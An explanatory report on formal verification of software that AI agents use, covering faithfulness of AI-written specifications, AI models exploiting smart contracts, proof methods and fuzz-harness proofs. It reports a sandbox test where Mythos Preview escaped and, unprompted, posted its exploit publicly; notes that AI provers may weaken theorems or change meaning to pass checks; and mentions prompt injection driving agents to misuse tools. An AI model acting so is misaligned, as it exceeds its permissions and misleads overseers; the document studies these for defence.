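A theorem can also be worthless because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, whatever B is. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Kimina, a model specialised in translating mathematics into Lean. The original step, from school algebra, was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45, which is correct because 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. The researchers changed 45 to 51 to see whether the translation would keep the error.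 Kimina declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false claim became provable. When the step had the correct value, Kimina had made x a real number.

The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a specification covers only messages that have an empty body and a valid signature over a non-empty body. No such message can exist, so every program meets the specification. A proof checker will accept the proof because it checks only whether the proof is valid, not whether the theorem is useful. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an AI prover rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement when it runs into a bug.

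A third kind of defect lies in what the theorem assumes about the surrounding programs. In the OSS-Verify project, Anthropic and the company Theorem have used fuzz harnesses as specifications. A fuzz harness is a short program that feeds generated inputs to one entry point of a library. An AI prover then shows that the harness never crashes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a small example of what this can miss. The example library opens a stream of data, reads it in chunks and closes it. The harness reads only once between opening and closing the stream. The proof that the harness never crashes is correct for every input up to 64 megabytes.

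An ordinary program would read from the stream several times. If the stream holds 64 bytes and the program requests 40 bytes twice, the second read should stop after the remaining 24. But the library compares the request with the total of 64, so the second read copies 40 bytes, including 16 past the end. The proof doesn't rule this out because the harness never reads twice.

Lim and colleagues propose writing a verification harness instead. It turns its input into an arbitrary sequence of calls and skips only calls that break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. A proof about this harness covers every program that obeys the rules. Lim's team built such harnesses for 29 of the libraries in OSS-Verify. On average, the original fuzz harnesses used 22.1% of a library's functions, while the new ones used 89.3%. These figures understate the difference in one respect, because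 they count the functions a harness calls but not the different orders in which it can call them. The new harnesses are harder to prove because the prover has to reason about arbitrarily long sequences of calls. The team released these harnesses as open challenges.

These theorems would still assume that the caller uses the library correctly. If an agent can call the library's functions directly as tools, a prompt injection can make the agent call them in a forbidden order. The tool server then has to enforce the order, or the library needs a proof that also covers misuse.

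### How faithfully AI systems write specifications

A specification is faithful if it means the same as the requirement it came from. Lean can check that a statement is well formed, but not that it is faithful. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% of the 227 also got high marks for faithfulness from two AI judges. (Tolmach and Klaus quote 89.5% and 60.5%, from an earlier version of the study.) Three human reviewers then examined all 67 well-formed translations that the judges had rejected, and for 54 of them a majority agreed that the translation was wrong. At least 27% of the well-formed translations therefore did not mean the same as the textbook statement.

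Feedback from Lean explains part of the gap. When the agent could see Lean's error messages, the share of well-formed translations rose by 49.3 percentage points on average, but statements that the judges rejected accounted for 22.1 of those points. Some repairs got a translation past Lean's checks by changing its meaning. The judges accepted 82.9% of the translations from runs of one or two steps, but only 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps.

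Translators may also correct mistakes that they ought to preserve, as Kimina did. This is dangerous in security work, because the mistake may be the vulnerability. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 reasoning steps from correct solutions, planted an error in each, and gave both versions to eight AI systems to translate. A separate AI prover then tried to prove or refute the translations. If it proved the translation of a false step, the translator had corrected the error. All four specialised translators did this often, and those that handled correct steps best did it most. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less. *LeanSide* (2026), a study of a system that checks students' proofs, found the same tendency. Human experts judged the translations unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones.

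AI systems have had more trouble writing specifications for programs than writing the programs themselves. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. For each problem, the models had to write a specification for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, stating which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. Agarwal's team ran the specifications on examples of valid and invalid inputs and of correct and incorrect outputs. Many of the examples came from contestants who had tried to break one another's programs.

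One of their examples is a search for the first position of 20 in the sorted list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A specification that requires only that the answer point to a 20 is too weak, because it also accepts the last 20. One that requires the list to be strictly increasing excludes this list. This second error is easy to miss because the proof still succeeds, but it doesn't cover lists with repeated values, and an attacker can supply one.

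The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Two other leading models did so for 57.8% and 51.1%, and three open-weight models for between 21.5% and 25.5%. Agarwal's team also looked at 187 problems where GPT-5.3 Codex's specification was wrong, and found that the model had solved 153 of them correctly in Python. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong, or about a quarter.

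For C programs, *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) also reports that the more capable of the three models it compares wrote more specifications that the verification tool accepted, but their specifications were not proportionally more faithful to the requirements.

When asked to specify a whole system, a model may also describe a famous design rather than the code it was given. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) asked AI systems to describe eleven pieces of real software in TLA+, a notation for systems in which many things happen at once. The software ranged from a simple lock to ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers. The tests check whether the description is well formed, runs, agrees with recorded runs of the real code, and satisfies the required safety properties.

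The team later reported in an article for SIGOPS, an association of operating-systems researchers, that leading models scored nearly perfectly on form but averaged about 46% on agreement with the code and 41% on the required properties. When the team asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that keeps copies on several servers, it reproduced the specification from the appendix of the paper that introduced Etcd's underlying method. For ZooKeeper, one of Anthropic's Sonnet models wrote a specification that kept every vote a server had cast, although the real code replaces the old vote with the new one, so a proof about that specification would be about a different election process from the one ZooKeeper uses.

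More recent results are much better. The SysMoBench team's own agent, Specula, gets full scores on all the current tasks, both for agreement with recorded runs and for the required properties. However, recorded runs cover only the behaviour that occurred in them, and in one test they never exercised one of the lock's operations. Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools. Over 94% of their translations were well formed, and GPT-5.2, which judged them, rejected 54 in all. Two newer models reviewed those 54 more closely and classified only 4 as real errors. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, the best current models seem to translate clear, familiar statements faithfully most of the time. Requirements for a new tool server are seldom as clear as a textbook theorem, and they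 may be incomplete.

### Smart contracts and an unstated property

Smart contracts show how much money can be lost when a specification omits a property. They are programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and they hold and transfer money without human involvement. The code of many smart contracts is public, and a successful attack pays immediately.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a research project with Anthropic, tested ten AI models on simulated copies of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together the models produced working exploits for 207 of them. To exclude cases that the models might remember from training, the researchers looked separately at contracts exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 exploited 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million, although two contracts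 made up 92% of that sum.

The team then ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. GPT-5's runs cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so an attacker would barely have made a profit. One flaw was in a function that calculated users' rewards. The developers had forgotten to mark it read-only, and every call credited the caller with extra tokens. A one-line specification that the function changes nothing would have ruled this out. The other flaw let anyone collect fees that belonged to someone else, and a real attacker used it four days after the agent found it.

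Models continued to improve at exploiting flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test based on 117 flaws from 40 audits, in which GPT-5.3 Codex scored 71.0% on exploitation, against 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. Both results predate Mythos Preview. However, OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits contracts, found that at least four of the flaws labelled "high severity" could not be exploited in practice. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, also object that the models may have seen the audit reports in training.

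The loss on 3 November 2025 at Balancer, an exchange where people trade crypto tokens held in shared pools, involved code that several firms had examined. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) cites an estimate of about $128 million. The published analyses trace the loss to a rounding error and do not mention AI.

The pool calculated the price of a trade by first multiplying the requested amount of a token by a conversion rate. It rounded the product down when it should have rounded up. If the rate is 1.1 and a trader takes 9 units, the product is 9.9, but the pool charges as if it were 9, so the trader gains almost a tenth. On a trade of millions of units, the error is still less than one unit, which hardly matters. The developers wrote in a code comment that the effect should be minimal.

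Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that the attackers first withdrew almost everything from the pool. They paid with pool shares they did not yet have, which Balancer allowed as long as they settled the debt later. With only tiny amounts left, the rounding errors became large enough to lower the value of a share. The attackers then bought the shares they owed at the lower price and kept the difference.

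Certora, a verification company, had itself reviewed these pools in 2022. It had proved that users' shares never add up to more than the recorded total, and that nobody can create shares without adding assets to the pool. The attack didn't need to violate either property. Certora has since named two properties that would have exposed the flaw:

- Swapping one token for another and back never yields more than the trader started with.
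- No operation by a user lowers the value of a share.

Both properties are hard to prove, even though they seem obvious in hindsight. In 2022 Certora simplified the pool's mathematics to make the proofs feasible, and such a simplification can hide small rounding errors. For Balancer's next version, Certora proved the round-trip property only for a simplified pool, because the full calculation was too complex for its prover.

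According to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), the firm reported the same rounding problem in a related type of pool in October 2021, but marked its severity as undetermined because it could not tell whether anyone could exploit it. In September 2022, the firm reviewed the pools that were later attacked, but the mathematics library was out of scope. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) report that OpenZeppelin had audited earlier versions, before the flaw existed.

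A contract can also fail because an assumption about the world outside it is false. Attackers took $292 million from Kelp DAO, another financial service on the blockchain, by compromising the only outside signer that approved messages for one of its contracts. Runtime Verification, the company where Tolmach and Klaus work, points out that the contract did what its designers intended. A proof of the contract would have had to assume that the signer was honest. If the developers had written that assumption down, someone might have questioned relying on a single signer to protect $292 million.

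### Checks that find bad specifications

The simplest check is a list of examples that the specification must accept and examples that it must reject. For Ana's folder, the specification must allow the tool to read an ordinary file and forbid it to read the login key through "..", a link, or a link swapped in at the last moment. The examples to reject deserve the most effort. In Agarwal's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex wrote passing specifications for 77% of the problems when they only had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and for 58% when they also had to reject bad ones. Past attacks are a good source of examples to reject. Trail of Bits advises developers to extend their tests after every new kind of attack, since attackers often reuse the same flaw elsewhere.

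To detect hypotheses that cannot all be true, the verifier can also require a proof that at least one realistic input satisfies them all. The translation of 3^x = 5 that makes x a natural number would fail this check, because no natural number satisfies the equation. If an AI system translates the requirements, its users can also plant errors in them, as Cornish and colleagues did, and see whether the translations preserve those errors.

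A verifier can test whether a specification is strong enough by planting a bug in the code, for example by reversing a comparison or removing a check, and trying the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not depend on the part that changed. In Balancer's case, a reviewer could have switched the rounding between down and up. If Certora's two theorems held either way, they would not have been evidence about rounding. A failed proof is harder to interpret. The study of specifications for C programs found that many proofs about faulty code failed for reasons unrelated to the fault, such as a specification that was wrong or too complex for the tool. A failure is therefore evidence that the specification caught the bug only if the same specification succeeds on the correct code. Preferably, the tool also produces an input that shows the violation.

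None of this reveals a requirement that nobody thought of, so people who did not write the code should review the specification. They are less likely to share the programmer's assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus list questions that a team should settle before proving anything about a queue shared by several programs, such as whether a request for memory can fail and whether a function can be called again before it has finished.

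AI reviewers are cheap enough to use first, but a second one may add little. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. A reviewer's alarms also become less informative as specification writers improve. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of wrong specifications and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If 30 in 100 specifications are wrong, it raises 27 true alarms and 7 false ones. If only one in 100 is wrong, about 8% of its alarms are true, and a busy team may start to ignore them.

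Human reviewers disagree too. One of the translated statements was about sets of matrices that contain the inverse of each of their members. The translation was false because Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. Three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10 for faithfulness. Reviewers have to know such definitions, and a single reviewer is not enough.

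Reviewers also need a specification short enough to read. Lim and colleagues checked each of their harnesses against the library's documentation. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used cryptographic libraries, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a harness covering them all would have been too long to review properly.

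## Choosing a proof method and the level of code to prove

A team with a finished specification still has to choose a proof method and decide whether the proof will be about the design, the source code or the compiled file that the processor runs. Some methods need no proof from the programmer, while others have taken experts years. Following one flaw through all of them shows what the extra effort achieves.

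An archive parser reads the number of records and the size of each record in bytes from a file. It multiplies them, reserves that many bytes of memory and copies the records in. The parser stores the count, the size and their product as 32-bit numbers, so none can exceed 2^32 − 1. Suppose an attacker sends an archive that declares 65,536 records of 65,537 bytes. The true product is 4,295,032,832, which is 2^32 + 65,536. The processor keeps only the lowest 32 bits, so the parser reserves just 65,536 bytes. The first record alone is one byte too long for that space, and copying the records overwrites whatever data lies beyond it.

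### Memory-safe languages and type systems

The easiest defence is to write the parser in a memory-safe language such as Rust. Rust's compiler includes a borrow checker, which rejects programs that might use memory after releasing it, or change data while another part of the program is reading it. The compiler often can't determine whether an index will fall inside a buffer, so it adds a check that runs with the program. In an ordinary release build, Rust would let the multiplication wrap round just as C does. The parser would reserve 65,536 bytes and then stop with an error at the first record, so the stranger could crash it but not overwrite anything.

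Old C code can get similar protection without a rewrite if it is compiled with Fil-C, a C and C++ compiler that adds the checks itself. According to Fil-C's *Memory Safe Inline Assembly*, the protection also covers processor instructions embedded in C code, where a mistake at worst halts the program.

These guarantees cover little beyond memory safety, and they don't apply where a programmer has switched the checks off, as in the virtual machine monitor where Mythos Preview found a flaw. They also depend on the language's rules being sound. Lean's developers (2026) report that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts, in 39,000 lines of Lean. The work took 27 working days with help from Claude, against an estimated five to six months without it. The developers also report that a coding agent, Antigravity, has written unsafe Rust,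 which switches the checks off, and proved it sound.

### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker, such as CBMC for C, translates the program into one large logical formula in which every input is an unknown. A solver then looks for inputs that break a rule, such as never writing outside a buffer. The formula has to be finite, so the tool replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, and this number is the bound. The programmer supplies the bound and sometimes a few extra rules, but doesn't have to write a proof.

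This method would find the parser's flaw quickly. The multiplication comes before any loop, and the first record overruns the buffer, so a bound of one record is enough. The tool would also print a count and a size that trigger the flaw.

The result covers every input, but only up to the bound. The flaw in FFmpeg needed a frame with 65,536 slices, so a check that copied the slice loop 100 times would have reported no error. Some tools also test whether a loop can run past the bound. If it can't, as when it reads a fixed-length header, the result is a full proof.

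### Conditions for an SMT solver

Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus remove the bound, but they require more work from the programmer, who must give each function a precondition and a postcondition. Callers must establish the precondition, and the function must then satisfy the postcondition when it returns. The verifier turns the code and conditions into formulas for an SMT solver to check, one function at a time. For a loop, the programmer also writes an invariant, a statement that holds before the loop and that every round preserves, so it holds after any number of rounds. For the copying loop, the invariant might be that after i records the parser has filled exactly i × size bytes and i is at most count.

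For the function that reserves the memory, the conditions are short:

- **Precondition:** count and size are any whole numbers from 0 to 2^32 − 1. A stranger chooses both, so the function cannot demand more.
- **Postcondition:** if the function returns a buffer, its length is count × size, worked out with unlimited integers.

The code reserves (count × size) mod 2^32 bytes, the remainder after dividing the product by 2^32. To test the postcondition, the verifier negates it and gives the solver three conditions that might hold together:

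- 0 ≤ count ≤ 2^32 − 1
- 0 ≤ size ≤ 2^32 − 1
- (count × size) mod 2^32 ≠ count × size

The solver returns "sat", for satisfiable, along with values such as count = 65,536 and size = 65,537. With these values, the left side of the last line is 65,536 and the right side is 4,295,032,832. The solver could return many other pairs, depending on its search, and an attacker could use any such pair as input.

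A programmer might add a check that reports an error if the product is smaller than count. That catches many overflows, but here the wrapped product is 65,536, the same as count, so the check passes and the solver can return the same pair again. A reliable check uses division before the multiplication. If size is not zero and count is greater than (2^32 − 1) / size, rounded down, the function returns an error. Since 2^32 − 1 is 65,535 × 65,537, the limit for records of 65,537 bytes is 65,535, and the function rejects the stranger's archive because it has 65,536 records.

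The proof now succeeds. If size is zero, the product is zero and cannot wrap. Otherwise the function reaches the multiplication only when count is at most (2^32 − 1) / size, rounded down. Multiplying both sides by size gives count × size ≤ 2^32 − 1, so taking the product mod 2^32 leaves it unchanged. The third condition therefore can't hold together with the check, and the solver returns "unsat", which means the postcondition holds for all 2^64 pairs of inputs. As with Ana's file tool, the specification should also limit refusals, by allowing the function to return an error only if the true product exceeds 2^32 − 1 or the machine has no memory left.

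Solvers are fast because they accept only a restricted logic. AWS runs one about a billion times a day to check access rules for stored data, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. A solver may run out of time on harder questions, such as those involving the product of two unknowns, and the programmer then breaks the proof into smaller steps. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) collected 849 proof tasks of this kind from operating systems, storage systems and other software verified with Verus. The average task had 496 lines of specification and 50 lines of proof. The paper's best AI agent completed more than 80% of the tasks, at about seven minutes each, so the work of writing these steps is already a weak reason to avoid this method.

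The solver is a large program, and a bug in it could let a false claim through. The seL4 team, who use Z3 and another solver for part of their work, write that these solvers do not give the same assurance as a proof assistant. One remedy is to produce evidence for the solver's answer that another program can check. CryptoLine, a tool described in *Formalization of security* (2026), sends equations about cryptographic code to a computer algebra system, turns the solution into a certificate and has Rocq check it.

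### COBALT

A solver can also help someone who doesn't intend to verify a whole program. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) presents COBALT, which scans C and C++ code for arithmetic that might wrap round and passes each suspicious expression to Z3. In one example, the allocation flaw with 16-byte records, Z3 found that the program would reserve only 572,662,240 bytes for 572,662,302 records. With count limited to 2^28 − 1, Z3 found no overflow ("unsat"), since the product is then at most 2^32 − 16. Z3 also found that under the OpenBSD comparison rule behind the crash, 0 and 2^31 each count as smaller than the other.

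Blain then ran COBALT on software in use. In F Prime, NASA's flight software, a programmer added a check so that later code could safely double a number, but the check itself doubles the number in 32 bits. For 2,147,483,649, the result overflows to 2 and the check passes. The developers of wolfSSL, a cryptographic library, merged a fix for another finding, although nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit it.

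A "sat" from COBALT proves only that the extracted expression can wrap around. Another part of the program may reject the dangerous values first, and Blain did not measure how often that happens. An "unsat" also covers only the expression checked, and the one published for the wolfSSL fix gives no evidence about whether the fix works. Blain tested the fix by having Z3 look for a 32-bit number greater than the largest 32-bit number, and no such number exists, whatever the code does.

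The title refers to a test that became public in April 2026. By Blain's account, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sandbox. It escaped and then, without instruction, emailed a researcher and posted its exploit on public websites. Anthropic has not said which kind of flaw the model used. Blain never saw the sandbox's code and treats reports of an arithmetic overflow as unverified. He therefore claims only that a COBALT scan would probably have found the flaw if it was an overflow of a kind COBALT covers, in C or C++ source that COBALT could read. The findings in other software make such scans worth running on sandbox code, but they are not evidence that a scan would have contained Mythos Preview.

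### Proof assistants

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, lets its user apply any mathematics they can express and justify. The argument about the division check does not depend on the words being 32 bits long, so a person can prove it once for words of any length. A solver that reasons about 32-bit numbers would need a separate run for each length. This generality matters more for claims such as "this compiler preserves the meaning of every program", which cover infinitely many programs and need proofs by induction over the programs' structure. People therefore mostly use proof assistants to prove isolation between virtual machines and properties of compilers.

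Formal verification used to take years of expert labour. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proved one stage of another compiler, CertiRocq, writing 7,800 lines in about four days with occasional human guidance. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand.

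That is a quick change from 2025, when the Galois researcher who tried the same thing with Claude Code probably lost time by using it. The most damaging mistakes were rare conceptual ones that caused no error in Lean. They were hard to find and fix because the agent wrote its misunderstanding into comments and later relied on those comments. Better models make fewer such mistakes, but somebody still has to read the definitions, which made up more than 60% of the resulting Lean code.

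For the software around an agent, this suggests using a memory-safe language for all new code and an SMT-based verifier for small tools whose required behaviour can be written as preconditions and postconditions, such as the program that copies documents out of the parser's compartment. Proof assistants are worth the effort for isolation layers, compilers and cryptography. If AI provers keep improving, proof assistants will become the better choice for more of this software, because their smaller trusted core requires no extra work from the user once the proof exists.

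### Design, source code or binary

All of these methods except the language checks can apply to a design, and most can also apply to source code or machine code. The level determines what someone relying on the proof must trust besides the specification and the checker.

| Subject of the proof | What it also trusts | How the allocation flaw could survive the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Whoever wrote the model of the program | The model uses unlimited integers, so nothing wraps |
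| Source code | The compiler and the description of the language | The compiler drops the division check |
| Compiled binary | The models of the processor and operating system | The processor model describes multiplication wrongly |

Design-level work is good at finding bugs. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalise the company's toolkit for building agents, mostly in Lean. A few short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on which of two activities happens first). But when a model reads TypeScript and writes Lean, it produces its own interpretation of the code, and proving a property of that interpretation does not prove it of the toolkit. Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translator that follows a defined meaning for each construct of the language. Such translators have bugs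 too, but correcting one rule corrects the translation of every program that uses it. A hand-written model may be the right thing to verify when the danger lies in the design itself, such as a protocol with its messages in the wrong order.

A proof about source code comes much closer to the running program, but it leaves out the compiler, and testers regularly find bugs in compilers. A verified compiler such as CompCert closes this gap. The Verified Software Toolchain, also described in *Formalization of security*, joins proofs about C implementations of the cryptographic functions SHA-256 and HMAC to CompCert's own proof, so the guarantee extends to the machine code. For some processors, the seL4 team instead used an ordinary compiler and then an automatic tool to prove that this particular output matches the C code.

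The remaining option is to prove the machine code directly. This suits cryptography, where programmers often write machine instructions by hand for speed, so there is no compiler to trust. AWS's s2n-bignum library contains 615 such routines for arithmetic on large numbers. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,013 proved properties of these routines, in 860,000 lines of proof.

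For ordinary programs, the best argument for proving binaries comes from a proof that the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published on 30 October 2026. It covers a whole Linux process on a 64-bit x86 processor (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). On such a system, the standard library, glibc, runs before a C program's own first line, setting up memory and choosing versions of common routines to suit the processor. The version it chose for comparing two strings has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the equivalent in musl, a simpler library, compiled for the simpler RISC-V processor, has 14 and 4. A proof about the C source would have assumed that all of this code was correct.

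Zellic's theorem covers every run from the moment Linux starts the process until it exits, including its use of memory, input and output. Every run that reaches the program's own code ends in the specified way. A run may crash during glibc's preparations, but the theorem still limits what the process can do before the crash. The theorem assumes a particular processor model, a single thread, a glibc built into the program file, a kernel that does not refuse memory requests, and no interference from outside the process. On a server with a different processor, glibc might choose another string routine, which the theorem would not cover.

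Leip calls the release a research preview, and the project was about six weeks old. It shows that proofs about ordinary x86 Linux programs are feasible, but nobody should rely on it yet to protect an installed parser. Other teams have gone further on simpler processors. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs about the compiled RISC-V code of 123 libraries. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues prove properties of the Signal messaging protocol's code for 64-bit ARM.

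Even a proof about the binary depends on the specifications and processor description being correct, and in the Signal proofs these run to about 26,000 lines. Engineers can test a processor description by running the same instructions on it and on real chips, as Reservoir's *LNSym* does for an Arm model in Lean. Every recompilation also produces new machine code, so somebody must repeat at least part of the proof. A binary proof therefore makes most sense for a library that one team compiles and many people install. For a tool server that changes weekly, proving the source code is more practical.

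### Timing and speculative execution

Even a faithful model of a processor usually describes what each instruction computes but not how long it takes. Suppose a tool server compares a caller's access token with a secret 16-byte token and stops at the first wrong byte, so it responds slightly later for each correct byte before that. An attacker who can measure the delay can find the token one byte at a time, with at most 256 guesses per byte, or 4,096 in all, plus repetitions to average out the noise. Without the leak, there are 2^128 possibilities. A proof of functional correctness would not rule out this attack, because the server still gives the right answer every time.

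The usual remedy is constant-time code, which here compares all 16 bytes whatever they contain. Mazzucato and colleagues prove that code is constant-time by adding a list to the machine model that records each address the program reads or writes and each branch it takes. Code is constant-time if any two runs with the same public data and different secrets produce the same list. The early-stopping comparison fails because a wrong first byte gives a shorter list than a right one. They proved the property for several s2n-bignum routines, directly on the machine code. Their lists leave out instructions such as division, whose duration can depend on its inputs, although a verifier could add them.

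Constant-time code can still leak through speculative execution. A processor often predicts which way a branch will go and runs ahead. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it read leave traces in its cache, a small fast memory. An attacker can detect those traces by timing. In the Spectre v1 attack, the mispredicted branch is a bounds check, so the processor briefly reads outside a buffer even though the program as written never does. *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (2025) notes that constant-time programming offers no protection against Spectre.

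*VellSSLH* (Priya, 2026) presents a verified defence for C code against Spectre v1. The compiler maintains a flag that is 0 on the correct path and all ones after a misprediction. Where a loaded value could leak a secret, the compiler combines it with the flag using bitwise "or", which leaves the value unchanged on the correct path but turns it into all ones on a mispredicted path, so it reveals nothing. Priya proved in Rocq that programs which pass the accompanying checker do not leak in this way. The protection increased running time by 1.86% for X25519, a widely used method of agreeing on keys, but across 24 cryptographic functions it was only 4% faster on average than LLVM's existing unverified defence.

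The theorem applies to LLVM's intermediate code, one step before machine code. If the compiler later ran short of registers and moved the flag to memory, a mispredicted path could load a stale "clean" flag and lose the protection. Priya's compiler keeps the flag out of memory, but the proof doesn't cover that step. According to *dfence* (2026), researchers are actively working on proofs that compilers preserve such guarantees. Spectre v1 is also only one of a family of attacks. *Triosecuris* (2026) offers verified protection against another, in which the attacker misdirects the processor's predicted jumps.

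Constant-time code protects a secret only if the program holding it does not leak it deliberately. An attacker who has taken over a parser in one compartment can make it send a password to a program in another by filling chosen parts of a shared cache. The other program reads the password by timing its own memory reads. seL4's confidentiality proof, which the verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed for 64-bit ARM in August 2026, does not cover this channel.

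To close a timing channel, the kernel has to give each program its own share of the caches where it can. When it switches between programs, it must flush the remaining shared hardware state and wait until a fixed time before starting the next one. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that x86 and the two Arm platforms researchers tested had no means of flushing much of this state, which left some channels impossible to close. A RISC-V research processor now has the necessary instructions, and a proof that seL4 uses them correctly is under way. An operator who rents x86 servers has no verified protection of this kind, and the simplest precaution is to run untrusted programs and programs that hold secrets on separate physical processors.

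### Faulty memory and concurrency

Software proofs also assume that memory keeps what a program stored there, but an attacker can sometimes break that assumption without any bug in the code. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip until bits flip in neighbouring rows that it isn't allowed to change. A flip in the tables that assign memory to programs can give the attacker access to other programs' data. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) cites Phoenix, a recent attack on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) describes a group of hardware countermeasures that open a new timing channel. A proof about a parser or a kernel does not protect against bit flips, so that protection has to come from the memory and its controller.

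Verifiers do know how to model concurrency, but they often leave it out to save work. The swap between check and use that threatened Ana's folder can also happen in memory. If another thread, a second activity inside the same program, can change count, it can replace a checked value of 10 with 65,536 just before the repaired allocation function multiplies. A proof that assumes a single thread, as Zellic's does, remains valid even when this attack succeeds. The programmer can prevent the swap by copying count to a private place, then checking and using the copy.

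Some kernels have such proofs, including CertiKOS, which Blain mentions. seL4's developers have so far avoided most of the problem by verifying the kernel for a single processor core. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to machines on which each core runs its own copy of seL4.

Joining the proof of a program to the proof of its kernel is also difficult, because other programs run and call the kernel while the first one waits. A tool server, for example, spends much of its time waiting for messages, and a proof about it has to assume that the other programs don't disturb its state. Sison found no kernel project, including seL4, that had tried to prove this for calls that wait on another program. seL4's reference manual describes the behaviour only in English. Sison's team has almost finished such proofs for a few of seL4's calls.

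## Turning fuzz tests into proofs

With any proof method, someone normally has to write a specification for each program. Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of that work by using fuzz harnesses that the developers of open-source libraries had already written. Claude then wrote the proofs. The project, which they published on 22 October 2026, produced theorems about 239 harnesses from 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz and found hundreds of bugs.

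### From a harness to a theorem

Suppose the developers of an archive parser have written this harness in C:

```c
int harness(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    archive *a = archive_open(data, size);
    if (a == NULL) return 0;
    while (archive_next(a)) { }
    archive_close(a);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer supplies a block of bytes and its length, but it can try only some of the possible blocks. The harness opens each block it receives as an archive, steps through every document, closes the archive and throws the result away.

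A verifier keeps the same function but asks for a proof about every block. The work has four steps:

1. Compile the harness, the parser and the standard C library into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design with a small, regular instruction set. Anthropic and Theorem used the C library musl.
2. Combine the bytes of that program with a machine model, which describes what each RISC-V instruction does and how Linux starts a process and answers its requests.
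3. State the theorem: for every input shorter than 64 MiB, the modelled process exits normally.
4. Have Claude write a proof in Rocq.

Each theorem covers inputs of up to 64 MiB (2^26 bytes), so the number of possible inputs has more than 160 million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. Taken literally, it also excludes an endless loop, but it doesn't limit running time. An attacker might still find an archive that takes the parser a week to process.

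A processor doesn't track where one buffer ends and the next begins. A proof of memory safety for a compiled program can therefore rule out reads past the end of a buffer only if the program contains sanitizer checks or the theorem counts such reads as errors.

Assertions can make a theorem much stronger without extra work. An assertion is a line that stops the program if some condition is false. The harness above has none, so its theorem would hold even if the parser returned nonsense. But developers of compression libraries often write a harness that compresses the input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original input. The same translation turns that harness into a theorem that this holds for every input under the limit.

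### Why people have so little to specify

All 239 theorems have the same form, but each is about a different program. People have to review the statement and the machine model once and read each harness, which is usually a page or less. The library's own developers have already decided which functions the harness calls and in what order.

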